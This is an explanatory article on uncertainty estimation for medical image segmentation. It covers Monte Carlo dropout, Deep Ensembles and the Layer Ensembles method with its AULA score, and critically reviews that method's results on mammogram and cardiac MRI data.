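# Uncertainty estimation for medical image segmentation in Karim Lekadir's group

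## Why a segmentation model should report its own uncertainty

Medical image segmentation labels each pixel of a scan (or voxel, in 3D) as background or as part of a structure, such as a tumour or a heart chamber. Neural networks do this well on average, but a standard network doesn't indicate how reliable each outline is. Uncertainty estimation methods provide this information, either as a map over the image or as a single number.

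*Layer Ensembles* (Kushibar, Campello and colleagues, 2022) shows two masses in mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. One contrasts sharply with the tissue around it, while the other is faint and appears in an image that also contains calcium deposits. A standard network outlines both. If its outline of the faint mass cuts off part of the tumour or includes healthy tissue, it still looks as crisp as a correct one. Kushibar and colleagues call this a silent failure and warn that it happens when a network is used in situations unlike those in its training.

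The error then passes into everything a clinic computes from the outline. *Semi-Automatic Algorithm for Breast MRI Lesion Segmentation Using Marker-Controlled Watershed Transformation* (Vesal, Diaz-Pinto and colleagues, 2017) describes segmentation as a crucial step in evaluating tumour volume. An outline 10% too wide in every direction overstates that volume by about a third. Cardiologists use outlines of the left ventricle to work out the ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. If the ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 60 ml when contracted, the fraction is 50%. An outline that misses 12 ml of the contracted ventricle raises it to 60%. In radiotherapy, clinicians use the outline to help decide where the dose goes.

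The mammogram example comes from the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Lab (BCN-AIM) at the University of Barcelona. Karim Lekadir, a research professor of the Catalan institution ICREA, directs the lab and still held the post in late November 2026, when Sáez interviewed him for *The mathematician who uses AI to save mothers and babies in Africa* (2026). Kaisar Kushibar, the first author of the Layer Ensembles paper, is an assistant professor at the university. According to the Bosch i Gimpera Foundation's *The University of Barcelona creates a spin-off that uses artificial intelligence* (2025), Kushibar is also an executive of Fedder AI, a spin-off that Lekadir co-founded.

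### Scoring the outline and scoring the confidence

A segmentation network first computes a probability for each pixel, for instance a 0.8 chance that the pixel belongs to the mass. A cut-off, usually 0.5, then turns these probabilities into an outline. Researchers therefore need separate measures for the outline and the probabilities.

The most common measure for outlines is the Dice score, the overlap between two outlines A and B:

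Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the number of pixels inside A. Suppose a radiologist marks 100 pixels as tumour and the network marks 80, of which 72 lie inside the radiologist's outline. The Dice score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.80, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The same boundary error lowers the score more on a small structure. A network that misses a rim one pixel thick scores 0.78 on a square of 10 by 10 pixels and 0.95 on a square of 40 by 40. Researchers also use different thresholds for a failed outline. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which covers CT and MRI scans, counts an outline as failed if its Dice score is below 0.7. For the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.82 and adds a limit on boundary error.

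The modified Hausdorff distance (MHD) measures how far apart two boundaries lie. The distance from each point on one boundary to the nearest point on the other is averaged, first in one direction and then in the other, and the MHD is the larger average. A lower MHD is better. Suppose 90 of the 100 points on a network's boundary lie exactly on the radiologist's line, while ten belong to a stray speck 20 pixels away. The average from the network's boundary to the radiologist's is 2 pixels, the average in the other direction is zero, and the MHD is 2 pixels. Such a small speck would hardly change the Dice score of a large mass.

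The usual measure of the predicted probabilities is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which at each pixel equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that NLL is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, so exaggerated confidence does not improve the score on average.

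A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches actual frequency, so that about 80% of the pixels it gives a 0.8 chance of being tumour are tumour. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration differs from accuracy. A network that labels 95% of pixels correctly but states 99.9% confidence in each is accurate but badly calibrated. Conversely, if tumours fill 5% of a set of images, a model that assigns 0.05 to every pixel is perfectly calibrated but never outlines a tumour. NLL depends on both properties, so a lower value does not by itself prove better calibration. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of brain tumour segmentation, observes that wrong voxels typically make up a small fraction of a scan. An average over the whole scan, including the background, therefore mostly reflects voxels that were never in doubt.

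### What the model has not learned and what the image does not show

The network's own probability can fail as an uncertainty score because it can be high even for an image unlike the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explain why in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Training fits a single function to the available data. Far from those data, the function still returns a value, often an extreme one, which the final layer converts into a probability close to 1.

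That answer leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the image and comes from noise, low resolution, or a border that no expert could place exactly. The faint breast mass may involve both. If the training set held few such masses, adding more would reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but the border would stay just as blurred.

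The distinction matters when choosing a method. *Navigating Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zepf, Frellsen and Feragen, 2024) studied prostate images that six experts had each outlined. The outlines differed little, apparently because of small drawing errors. The ordinary probabilities of a U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, reproduced that variation at least as well as methods designed for the purpose, although the test set had only seven images. In a collection of lung scans with four annotations per image, the experts often disagreed about whether there was a lesion, and Zepf and colleagues advise against a single fixed prediction for such cases. They propose using epistemic uncertainty to check whether an image resembles the training data before anyone relies on the rest of the output.

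In practice, the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less clear. Ziaee and Ovens (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, list variability between annotators as a source of epistemic uncertainty, whereas Zepf and colleagues treat it as aleatoric.

### Monte Carlo dropout and Deep Ensembles

Both standard methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty collect several predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ. The predictions should differ only where the training data leave the answer open.

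Monte Carlo dropout obtains multiple predictions from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network does not fit its training examples too closely. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani keep it on. They run the same image through the network T times without changing the trained weights, switching off a different random set of units each time, and compute the mean and spread of the T outputs. They justify the method by showing that a network with dropout before every weight layer approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all the models compatible with the data instead of choosing one.

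Segmentation studies apply MC dropout in different ways. *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025) places dropout after every block of a U-Net and runs 50 passes. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) runs 30 passes with dropout only just before the final output module, so the earlier layers compute the same features each time. *Confidence is Not Reliability* adds dropout to an already trained network, which the original theory does not cover. The spread of the predictions thus depends on where the dropout sits and how strong it is, as well as on what the network has learned. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly object that a true Bayesian answer has to depend on the training data, while a dropout rate that isn't tuned to the data does not. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an average over many networks with shared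 weights.

That reading led them to Deep Ensembles, which use networks that are separate in fact:

1. Set up M networks with the same design and different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
2. Train each one independently on the full training set, with the examples in a different random order.
3. Run a new image through all M networks.
4. Average the probabilities to get the prediction, and use the disagreement as the uncertainty.

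Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, a common way to make ensemble members differ. This worsened performance, because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights and a random order of training examples made the networks differ enough. In their tests, which did not include medical segmentation, Deep Ensembles matched or clearly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout.

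### Variance, entropy and mutual information

Suppose that T passes, or T networks, give a pixel the probabilities p₁ to p_T of belonging to the mass, with mean p̄. Three measures of uncertainty are in common use:

- Variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean: (1/T) Σ (p_t − p̄)².
- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean, H(p̄), where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). It peaks at p̄ = 0.5.
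- Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the separate outputs: H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ H(p_t).

With more than two labels, as in a heart scan with several structures, the entropy becomes a sum of −p log p over all the labels. A small calculation with four outputs shows how the measures differ:

| Four outputs for one pixel | Mean | Variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
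|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Predictive entropy is equally high whether a model's separate outputs are all uncertain or are each confident but disagree. Mutual information distinguishes these cases, so *Confidence is Not Reliability* uses predictive entropy for total uncertainty, the average entropy of the separate outputs for the aleatoric part, and mutual information for the epistemic part.

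Papers use "variance" for different quantities, which has caused some confusion. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* prefers mutual information, arguing that variance is high near a mean of 0.5 even when the passes agree. That is true of p̄(1−p̄), the variance of the label itself, but the variance across passes is zero whenever the passes agree, as the table shows. *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) classes predictive variance as aleatoric, while *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* uses the variance across passes as an epistemic measure. *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection* (2018) separates the variance that the network learns to output from the variance across repeated passes.

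Variance across passes and mutual information can still rank pixels differently. Outputs of 0.45 and 0.55 have the same variance as outputs of 0.01 and 0.11, but the second pair has about five times the mutual information. But no measure of disagreement can detect an error that all the outputs share. If the pixel in the top row of the table is in fact healthy tissue, its variance and mutual information are still zero.

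### From a map to a decision about the whole image

These measures, calculated at every pixel, form an uncertainty map that can show a radiologist which stretch of a border to check. A hospital that processes thousands of scans also needs one score per image to decide which scans the radiologist should open. *Better than Average* (2026) likewise argues that rejecting only the doubtful parts of an outline has little benefit, because a specialist must then review the image anyway.

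The simplest image-level score is the sum of the uncertainty map, which Kushibar and colleagues use for variance, entropy and mutual information. Because uncertainty collects along borders, this sum tends to be higher for large objects, which have longer borders. For example, a large, well-outlined mass with 400 border pixels and a variance of 0.02 at each scores 8, while a small, badly outlined mass with 60 border pixels at 0.10 scores 6 and so appears safer. Dividing by the number of pixels in the image does not change this ranking when all images have the same size.

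*IMPACT-Seg* instead averages within the predicted structure, or within a band around its boundary. This removes the effect of size, but if the network misses a structure completely, there is no predicted region to average over, and *IMPACT-Seg* has to report such cases separately as undetectable failures. Any score also needs a cut-off. The hippocampus study chose its cut-offs on 30% of the segmentations, for which it had reference outlines, and applied them to the remaining 70%. A hospital would likewise need a set of checked cases before it could use a score.

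### The cost of several predictions

| Method | Networks to train | Networks to store | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | often 10 to 50 |
| Deep Ensembles | M, by default 5 | M | M |

Gal and Ghahramani note that the dropout passes can run in parallel without increasing the waiting time, but memory limits how many can run at once. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* had to split its 30 passes into groups of five, and 3D scans need far more memory than single images. Deep Ensembles need fewer passes but require training several networks. Snapshot ensembles, a variant, require less training because they save copies of one network at successive points late in its training, but the copies still take up storage and each has to process every new image.

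Ziaee and Ovens conclude that no method is best in all settings. They consider ensembles justifiable for safety-critical work that isn't urgent, and lighter single-model methods better suited to rapid quality control, though methods based on a single fixed prediction may not fully capture epistemic uncertainty. Kushibar and colleagues wanted to avoid that trade-off by matching Deep Ensembles, which they regarded as the most reliable method available, with one network and one pass. They also wanted a score for the whole image that would identify poor segmentations better than a sum over pixels. Their method, Layer Ensembles, treats outputs from different depths of a single network as the members of the ensemble.

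## How Layer Ensembles gets uncertainty from one network

Layer Ensembles builds on the U-Net, a network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder shrinks an image step by step through a series of blocks, so that each position in the smaller grid summarises a larger area of the original. If it halves the resolution four times, an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16. The decoder then enlarges the grid to the original image size. Skip connections carry features from each encoder block directly to the decoder block of the same size, restoring fine detail lost in the shrinking. A standard U-Net produces a single outline at the end of the decoder.

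Kushibar and colleagues attach ten segmentation heads at successive depths of such a network. Each head is a small output module that turns the features at one layer into a full outline. Because the features differ in size between layers, each head also enlarges its output to full size. The method doesn't depend on the U-Net, and their published code can attach heads to whichever layers the user names.

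### Training the heads and merging their outlines

Each training step treats all ten heads alike:

1. The image goes through the network once, and every head produces an outline.
2. A loss function compares each outline with the same reference outline.
3. The ten losses add up to one total, L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₀.
4. The training algorithm adjusts all the weights, in the heads and in the network they share, to reduce this total.

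For breast masses, the loss measures overlap, as the Dice score does. For the heart, the loss is cross-entropy, a per-pixel score equivalent to the NLL, weighted 0.1 for background and 0.3 for each of the three cardiac structures.

The loss at one head can change only that head and the layers before it, so the first layer learns from all ten losses and the last layer from only one. Early layers have to supply features for later layers and also support an outline of their own, and these two demands can conflict. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2025) adapted networks with several outputs to devices with only kilobytes of memory. In a test on photographs, it found that the NLL rose slightly when the ensemble reached ten members, because the extra losses disturbed the shared weights. The network and task were different, but the result suggests that adding heads doesn't improve performance indefinitely.

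When the trained network receives a new image, one pass again yields ten outlines. Kushibar and colleagues merged them in two ways, by averaging and by a weighted vote using an algorithm called STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation). Medical researchers use STAPLE to combine outlines drawn by several people, and Layer Ensembles uses it to combine the outlines from the heads. STAPLE makes a first estimate of the true outline, estimates how reliably each head marked the pixels inside and outside it, and recomputes the outline with more weight on the reliable heads. It repeats this until the estimates stop changing. Because STAPLE estimates reliability from consensus, if most heads make the same mistake, it gives those heads the most weight. The two ways of merging gave similar results, and the paper reports those from STAPLE.

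Layer Ensembles also uses the separate outputs to make an uncertainty map. At each pixel, it calculates variance, entropy and mutual information from the heads' probabilities, rather than from those of repeated passes or separate networks.

### Prediction depth

The reason to expect disagreement between depths to be informative comes from Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They studied networks that classify whole images, and asked how early the answer was settled. After each layer they placed a k-nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 30, which finds the 30 training images whose features most resemble those of the new image and takes a majority vote of their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this classifier and all later ones give the network's final answer. If the classifiers after layers 1 to 6 answer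 dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat and the network's final answer is cat, the prediction depth is 4.

Predictions settled in early layers for typical images of a class and in later layers for confusing or mislabelled ones. Baldock and colleagues also trained 25 copies of one network and compared the prediction depth in one copy with the predictions of the other 24. When the prediction for an image settled early in the one copy, the predictions of the others mostly matched one another. The layers of one network therefore provide some of the information that would otherwise require an ensemble.

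Early settling is a sign of consistency, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Answers that settled early were right more often on average, though for some images all the networks settled early on the same wrong class. The experiments used small photographs and pictures of digits and clothing, so they don't show that the pattern holds for outlines in medical scans.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are hard to apply to segmentation because every pixel needs a label. The breast training set of Kushibar and colleagues has 576 image patches of 256 by 256 pixels, or about 38 million pixels. A classifier working at full resolution would have to search that many stored examples for each new pixel. Segmentation heads avoid this search, but they also change what prediction depth measures. Baldock and colleagues added their classifiers to an already trained network, whereas segmentation heads are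 trained with the network and push its early layers towards usable outlines.

Two outlines are rarely identical, so the new definition also needs a tolerance. Kushibar and colleagues define the prediction depth as the largest L for which the Dice score between outputs L−1 and L is below 0.90. They took this threshold from the agreement between human operators outlining the heart and also used it for breast masses.

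### The area under the layer agreement curve

Prediction depth reduces the sequence of outlines to one whole number. The area under the layer agreement curve (AULA) uses the size of every change. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the outlines from n successive heads. The agreement at step t is the Dice score between neighbours:

a_t = Dice(S_t, S_{t+1}), for t = 1, …, n−1

Plotting a_t against depth gives the layer agreement curve, and AULA is the area under it. A high AULA means that the layers agree and uncertainty is low. Kushibar and colleagues don't specify how to calculate the area. The usual choice is the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines:

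AULA = Σ (a_t + a_{t+1}) / 2, summed over t = 1, …, n−2

The calculation can leave out some of the first heads, whose outlines are the crudest. For breast masses, Kushibar and colleagues had the best results when they skipped the first three of the ten, which leaves seven outputs and six agreements. Here is an invented example with seven outputs, numbered from 1 after skipping:

| Invented case | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | a₅ | a₆ | AULA | Prediction depth |
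|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mass | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 4.85 | settled from the first output |
| Faint mass | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 3.765 | 5 |

The maximum with seven outputs is 5. For the faint mass, the last agreement below 0.90 is the 0.85 between outputs 4 and 5, so the prediction depth is 5. The last two outlines agree well for both masses, and more than three quarters of the difference in AULA comes from the first three agreements. A score based only on the final outputs would separate the two masses much less clearly.

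AULA uses the Dice score, which is relative to the size of the object, so it avoids the bias against large objects that comes from summing an uncertainty map. It has a milder bias against small objects, because the same shift in the border lowers their Dice score more.

Comparing only neighbouring layers can also miss a gradual change. Suppose each of seven outlines contains the one before it, and every neighbouring pair has a Dice score of 0.92. The last outline then has 2.6 times the area of the first, and their Dice score is only 0.55. AULA is still 4.6 out of 5, and no neighbouring pair falls below the 0.90 threshold. The original definition of prediction depth avoids this problem because it compares every layer with the final answer.

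If the network misses a mass at every depth, all the outlines are empty and the Dice score becomes 0/0. Software that counts two empty outlines as identical would give this complete failure the highest possible AULA.

### Earlier methods that take several outputs from one network

Kushibar and colleagues name deep sub-ensembles as the closest earlier method. *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (2019) describes the method as an approximation to Deep Ensembles. Valdenegro-Toro trained one complete network, froze its early part, and trained several copies of the final part, each starting from different random weights. The copies all produce their outputs at the same depth. The method's error rate was always higher than that of Deep Ensembles, but its negative log-likelihood came close when the copied part included enough layers.

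*Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) had already combined outputs from different depths of one network. It treats the right depth as unknown. The network applies one shared output block after each intermediate block and learns a probability for each depth. It then averages the outputs, weighted by these probabilities, to make a prediction in a single pass. Layers too shallow to explain the data receive a low probability and only prepare features for later layers. Layer Ensembles instead has a separate head at each depth and gives every head an equal share of the training loss, so the user has to decide which early outputs to skip.

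The nearest precedent is *High Frequency EEG Artifact Detection with Uncertainty via Early Exit Paradigm* (2021). Qendro, Campbell and colleagues used a U-Net to mark the parts of an electroencephalography (EEG) recording, which measures the brain's electrical activity, that came from eye movements, chewing and other disturbances. This is segmentation of time points instead of pixels. They placed an output, or early exit, after each decoder block, weighted the losses of all five outputs equally, and averaged the predictions from one pass. The exits made the network 1.1 times slower, while Monte Carlo dropout with five passes made it 5.2 times slower. Later that year, the same group applied early exits to medical image classification in *Early Exit Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* and reported better calibration than Deep Ensembles.

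Ensembles of outputs from different depths, trained together and read in a single pass, were not new in 2022, even for a U-Net. The Layer Ensembles paper cites neither the depth uncertainty work nor these early-exit studies. Kushibar and colleagues extended the approach to segmenting 2D and 3D medical images. Their more original step was to use the order of the outputs. The earlier methods pool the predictions as members of an ensemble, while AULA measures how the outline changes from one depth to the next and combines those changes into a score for the whole image.

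Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2022) also used the name Layer Ensembles for a different method that keeps several alternative sets of weights for each layer and combines them into many different networks.

### Is it equivalent to Deep Ensembles?

Kushibar and colleagues write that their method "can be considered equivalent" to Deep Ensembles. They reason that starting each head from its own random weights is enough to make the errors partially independent, and that the outputs can then be combined in the same way.

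In Deep Ensembles, however, all of each network's weights start at random, and each network trains on the examples in its own order. The heads in Layer Ensembles train on the same examples at the same time and share most of the layers beneath them. If an early layer fails to respond to a faint border, every later head receives features that lack it.

A standard formula shows the cost of shared errors. If M predictions each have an error variance of σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

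σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Averaging five independent predictions reduces the variance to 0.20σ². If the predictions have a correlation ρ of 0.8, a value chosen here for illustration, averaging five reduces it only to 0.84σ² and averaging ten to 0.82σ². The expected disagreement between the predictions shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ, so heads that make the same mistakes look more certain than they should.

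The heads also differ in quality. *SAE* (2024) describes networks with early exits as ensembles of models of varying capacity. In *Robust and Efficient Uncertainty Aware Biosignal Classification via Early Exit Ensembles*, Campbell, Qendro and colleagues (2022) gave the earlier exits extra parameters because their weaker features reduced the ensemble's accuracy. The members of a Deep Ensemble are interchangeable, so their disagreement reflects chance differences in training. In Layer Ensembles, an early head may disagree with a late one on every image because it works from cruder features. More training data would not necessarily remove that disagreement, so it is not a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty, though it is still useful if it grows on difficult images.

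Experiments partly support the claim. Campbell and colleagues measured how far each member's prediction lay from the ensemble average on EEG recordings. Early exits from one network were about as diverse as separate networks of different depths, which suggests that differences in depth can replace some of the diversity that comes from separate training. Random head weights seem to contribute much less. Kushibar and colleagues also tested a multi-head network on breast masses, and its NLL was almost the same as a plain network's. In *Practical uncertainty quantification for brain tumor segmentation*, Fuchs, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022) object that no one had shown that earlier parameter-sharing ensembles learn diverse functions. *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (2023) says that previous work on uncertainty in early-exit networks had not dealt with the dependence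 between successive exits.

In *Single-pass uncertainty estimation with layer ensembling for regression*, Tilman, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2023), a group in Belgium, adapted Layer Ensembles to predict the radiation dose at each point in patients with head and neck cancer, and compared it with a Deep Ensemble of ten networks. Their best version was significantly less accurate than the Deep Ensemble, perhaps partly because they used only the final output as the prediction, while the Deep Ensemble averaged all ten. The uncertainty maps were about equally informative, with an average correlation of 0.6 between uncertainty and error for both methods, and Layer Ensembles took about a quarter of the time.

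Tilman and colleagues attached heads only to the decoder. When they tried heads on the encoder or at the narrowest point of the network, the uncertainty estimates were poor. A U-Net recovers fine detail late, through its skip connections, so outlines from the encoder can change a lot even on easy images. The choice of heads in Layer Ensembles affects what the uncertainty score means. Deep Ensembles avoids this complication because all its members have the same design.

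## What the tests on breast and cardiac images showed

Kushibar and colleagues tested Layer Ensembles on breast masses in mammograms and on the heart in MRI scans. The mammograms came from the Breast Cancer Digital Repository (BCDR), a public collection that includes hand-drawn outlines of the masses. The researchers used 886 images from 394 patients, split into 576 for training, 134 for validation and 176 for testing, and kept all images of a patient in the same group. They cropped a patch centred on each mass.

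Segmenting these patches is easier than clinical work because every patch contains a mass in a known place. The breast test therefore can't show whether the uncertainty score would flag a mass the network missed, or an outline drawn around healthy tissue elsewhere in the breast.

The heart scans came from the M&Ms challenge, an international segmentation competition that Campello and Lekadir helped run, and were made on scanners from four manufacturers. Kushibar and colleagues kept the competition's split of 175 training, 40 validation and 160 test cases. The networks had to label the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle, both when the heart was full and when it was contracted. The researchers cropped these scans too, so that the heart lay in the centre.

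Kushibar and colleagues compared Layer Ensembles with a plain U-Net and with a Deep Ensemble of five networks. Their project page adds a multi-head network to the comparison, which also needs only one network and one pass. They did not include Monte Carlo dropout, although they call it one of the most commonly used methods in the paper. The paper also gives no running times, so the evidence on speed comes from other groups.

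### Accuracy and calibration

| Method | Breast Dice | Breast MHD | Breast NLL | Heart Dice | Heart MHD | Heart NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.865 | 1.429 | 2.312 | 0.900 | 1.061 | 0.182 |
| Multi-head network | 0.865 | 1.457 | 2.191 | 0.892 | 1.418 | 0.228 |
| Deep Ensembles | 0.870 | 1.373 | 0.615 | 0.896 | 1.465 | 0.157 |
| Layer Ensembles | 0.872 | 1.317 | 0.306 | 0.903 | 1.302 | 0.173 |

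The methods produced about equally good outlines. On breast masses, Layer Ensembles had a significantly higher Dice score than the plain network, but not than Deep Ensembles. On the heart, its Dice score was significantly higher than that of Deep Ensembles, by 0.007, while the plain network had the lowest boundary error. All these differences are small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.1 for the Dice score. The significance tests compare images, and Kushibar and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so a difference of a few thousandths could also come from chance differences in the starting weights.

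Calibration differed much more. On breast masses, the NLL of Layer Ensembles was half that of Deep Ensembles and less than a seventh of the plain network's. If the NLL is an average per pixel, the plain network's 2.312 is far worse than the 0.69 it would score by giving every pixel a probability of 0.5. Since its outlines were mostly good, it must have given the wrong label a probability close to 1 at many of the pixels it misclassified.

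The training loss probably explains part of this. The cross-entropy loss used for the heart rewards well-calibrated probabilities, while the overlap loss used for breast masses does not. On the heart, the paper's three methods scored similarly, although Deep Ensembles was significantly better calibrated than Layer Ensembles (0.157 against 0.173). The large gain on breast masses may therefore depend on starting from a badly overconfident network. No experiment in the paper tests this by training the same task with both losses.

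Kushibar and colleagues also average each method's rank over all twelve of their measures. Layer Ensembles come first with an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.08 for Deep Ensembles and 2.33 for the plain network. Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.002 in Dice counts as much as a halved NLL. Nine of the measures concern the heart, and several of those overlap.

### The effect of skipping heads

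The results depend on how many early heads the user leaves out. For the figures above, Kushibar and colleagues skipped three on breast masses and five on the heart, because these choices gave the strongest correlation between uncertainty and the quality of the outline. Skipping fewer heads lowered the heart NLL to 0.140, better than Deep Ensembles, and the outlines were no worse. Keeping only the last head is the same as using a plain network.

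One pass produces all ten outlines, so a hospital could use one set of heads for the probabilities and another for AULA with almost no extra computation, but it would still have to choose both sets. The paper does not say whether the choice was based on the validation images or the test images. If it was based on the test images, the reported correlations and the 0.140 are somewhat optimistic. Deep Ensembles had no comparable setting to tune.

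### Does uncertainty track the quality of the outline?

Kushibar and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to test whether the scores identify bad outlines. It ranks the test images by uncertainty and by the quality of their outlines, and measures how well the two orders match, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The table gives the results for AULA and for the strongest of the three pixel measures, summed over the image.

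| Image-level score | Breast, with Dice | Breast, with MHD | Heart, with Dice | Heart, with MHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensembles, best pixel measure | −0.785 | 0.764 | −0.433 | 0.499 |
| Layer Ensembles, best pixel measure | −0.620 | 0.598 | −0.221 | 0.313 |
| Layer Ensembles, AULA | 0.785 | −0.730 | 0.649 | −0.571 |

The signs in the second row follow the project page. The preprint reverses them, which would mean that Layer Ensembles was more uncertain about its better outlines. The project page's signs make sense because Dice should fall and boundary error should grow as pixel uncertainty rises, as they do for Deep Ensembles. AULA has the opposite sign because a high value means agreement.

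On breast masses, AULA correlates with Dice as well as the variance of Deep Ensembles does, and slightly less well with boundary error. On cardiac images it is clearly stronger, which is the best result for Layer Ensembles in the paper. The pixel measures from Layer Ensembles do worse than those from Deep Ensembles in every column, so the advantage comes from AULA and not from the heads' disagreement at each pixel. This fits poorly with the claim by Kushibar and colleagues that the uncertainty maps of Layer Ensembles are more meaningful and those of Deep Ensembles overconfident. They support the claim with a few example images, which don't test whether a map marks the right places. The pixel measures don't test this either, because they are summed over the image.

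A second test imitates quality control. The researchers flag the images with the highest uncertainty for manual correction and plot how many poor outlines, those with a Dice score below 0.90, remain as they flag more. If 40 of 100 outlines were poor, a radiologist guided by a perfect uncertainty score would find all 40 by checking 40 images, compared with about 16 by checking 40 at random. The researchers summarize the result as the area under the curve, which is smaller when the poor outlines are found sooner.

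Layer Ensembles with AULA did slightly better than Deep Ensembles with variance on breast masses, the whole heart and each heart structure. On the heart, both methods' curves at first fell almost as steeply as the ideal line, which suggests that both find the worst failures early.

The breast result is hard to apply because it uses a cut-off of 0.90 taken from cardiac segmentation, and no method averaged that high on breast masses. A few very bad outlines can pull an average down, but a large share of the masses probably still counted as poor. If so, even a perfect uncertainty score would send many of the images to a radiologist. A hospital would learn more from a test of how well AULA finds rare, serious failures.

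### Prediction depth on corrupted images

Kushibar and colleagues tested prediction depth, the layer after which the outline settles, by corrupting the test images. They added random noise to the heart scans. The breast network was robust to noise, so for the mammograms they used random convolutions, which filter an image with random weights and change its texture. They then measured prediction depth with none, half or all of the images corrupted.

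As the share of corrupted images rose, the distribution of prediction depth moved towards deeper layers on both datasets. Heart scans generally had a higher prediction depth than mammograms, which is consistent with the view that they are harder to segment. The test shows that prediction depth responds to strong artificial corruption across a group of images. It does not measure how often a cut-off would catch individual corrupted images or raise false alarms, and it does not compare prediction depth with Deep Ensembles.

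### Was Deep Ensembles given its best score?

The cardiac comparison between Layer Ensembles and Deep Ensembles changes both the ensemble members and the way their disagreement is turned into a score. AULA compares whole outlines by their Dice score, while Deep Ensembles relied on sums of pixel uncertainty, which favour small structures. Kushibar and colleagues could have compared the Deep Ensemble's five outlines by Dice too. Roy and colleagues had already proposed such a score in 2019, the average Dice between every pair of outlines, which for five networks means ten pairs.

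Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of score matters in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*. They compared methods on six datasets, including M&Ms, and pairwise Dice between the members of a Deep Ensemble performed best overall. Pairwise Dice between Monte Carlo dropout passes was a close second. Average pixel entropy was usually among the worst scores, even when it came from the same ensemble. They did not test Layer Ensembles, but their result makes it quite possible that a Deep Ensemble scored by pairwise Dice would close the gap between 0.649 and 0.433 on the cardiac images.

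Zenk and colleagues also object to Spearman's correlation as the main test. Suppose four outlines have errors (1 − Dice) of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. Swapping the first two in the ranking lowers the correlation as much as swapping the last two, but only the first swap puts a bad outline ahead of a good one. They prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is calculated by averaging the error of the images above a given confidence level, then averaging the results over all levels. A lower AURC is better, and a random ranking scores the average error of the whole test set. AURC needs no fixed definition of a poor outline, and it improves with better outlines as well as with a better ranking.

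They also handled M&Ms differently, training on scans from one manufacturer and testing on that manufacturer and the three others, because a change of scanner is a realistic cause of failure. Kushibar and colleagues report a single result for the whole test set. That average can hide whether a score that works on familiar scanners fails on a new one, where a hospital would need it most.

Pairwise Dice can also miss failures. In a kidney scan that Zenk and colleagues show, all members of the ensemble marked the same wrong regions outside the kidneys, so the score was high and the failure went undetected.

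### Tests by other groups

Several groups have since built on Layer Ensembles or used it as a baseline. Their tests measure accuracy, calibration or pixel uncertainty, and none of those described here uses AULA.

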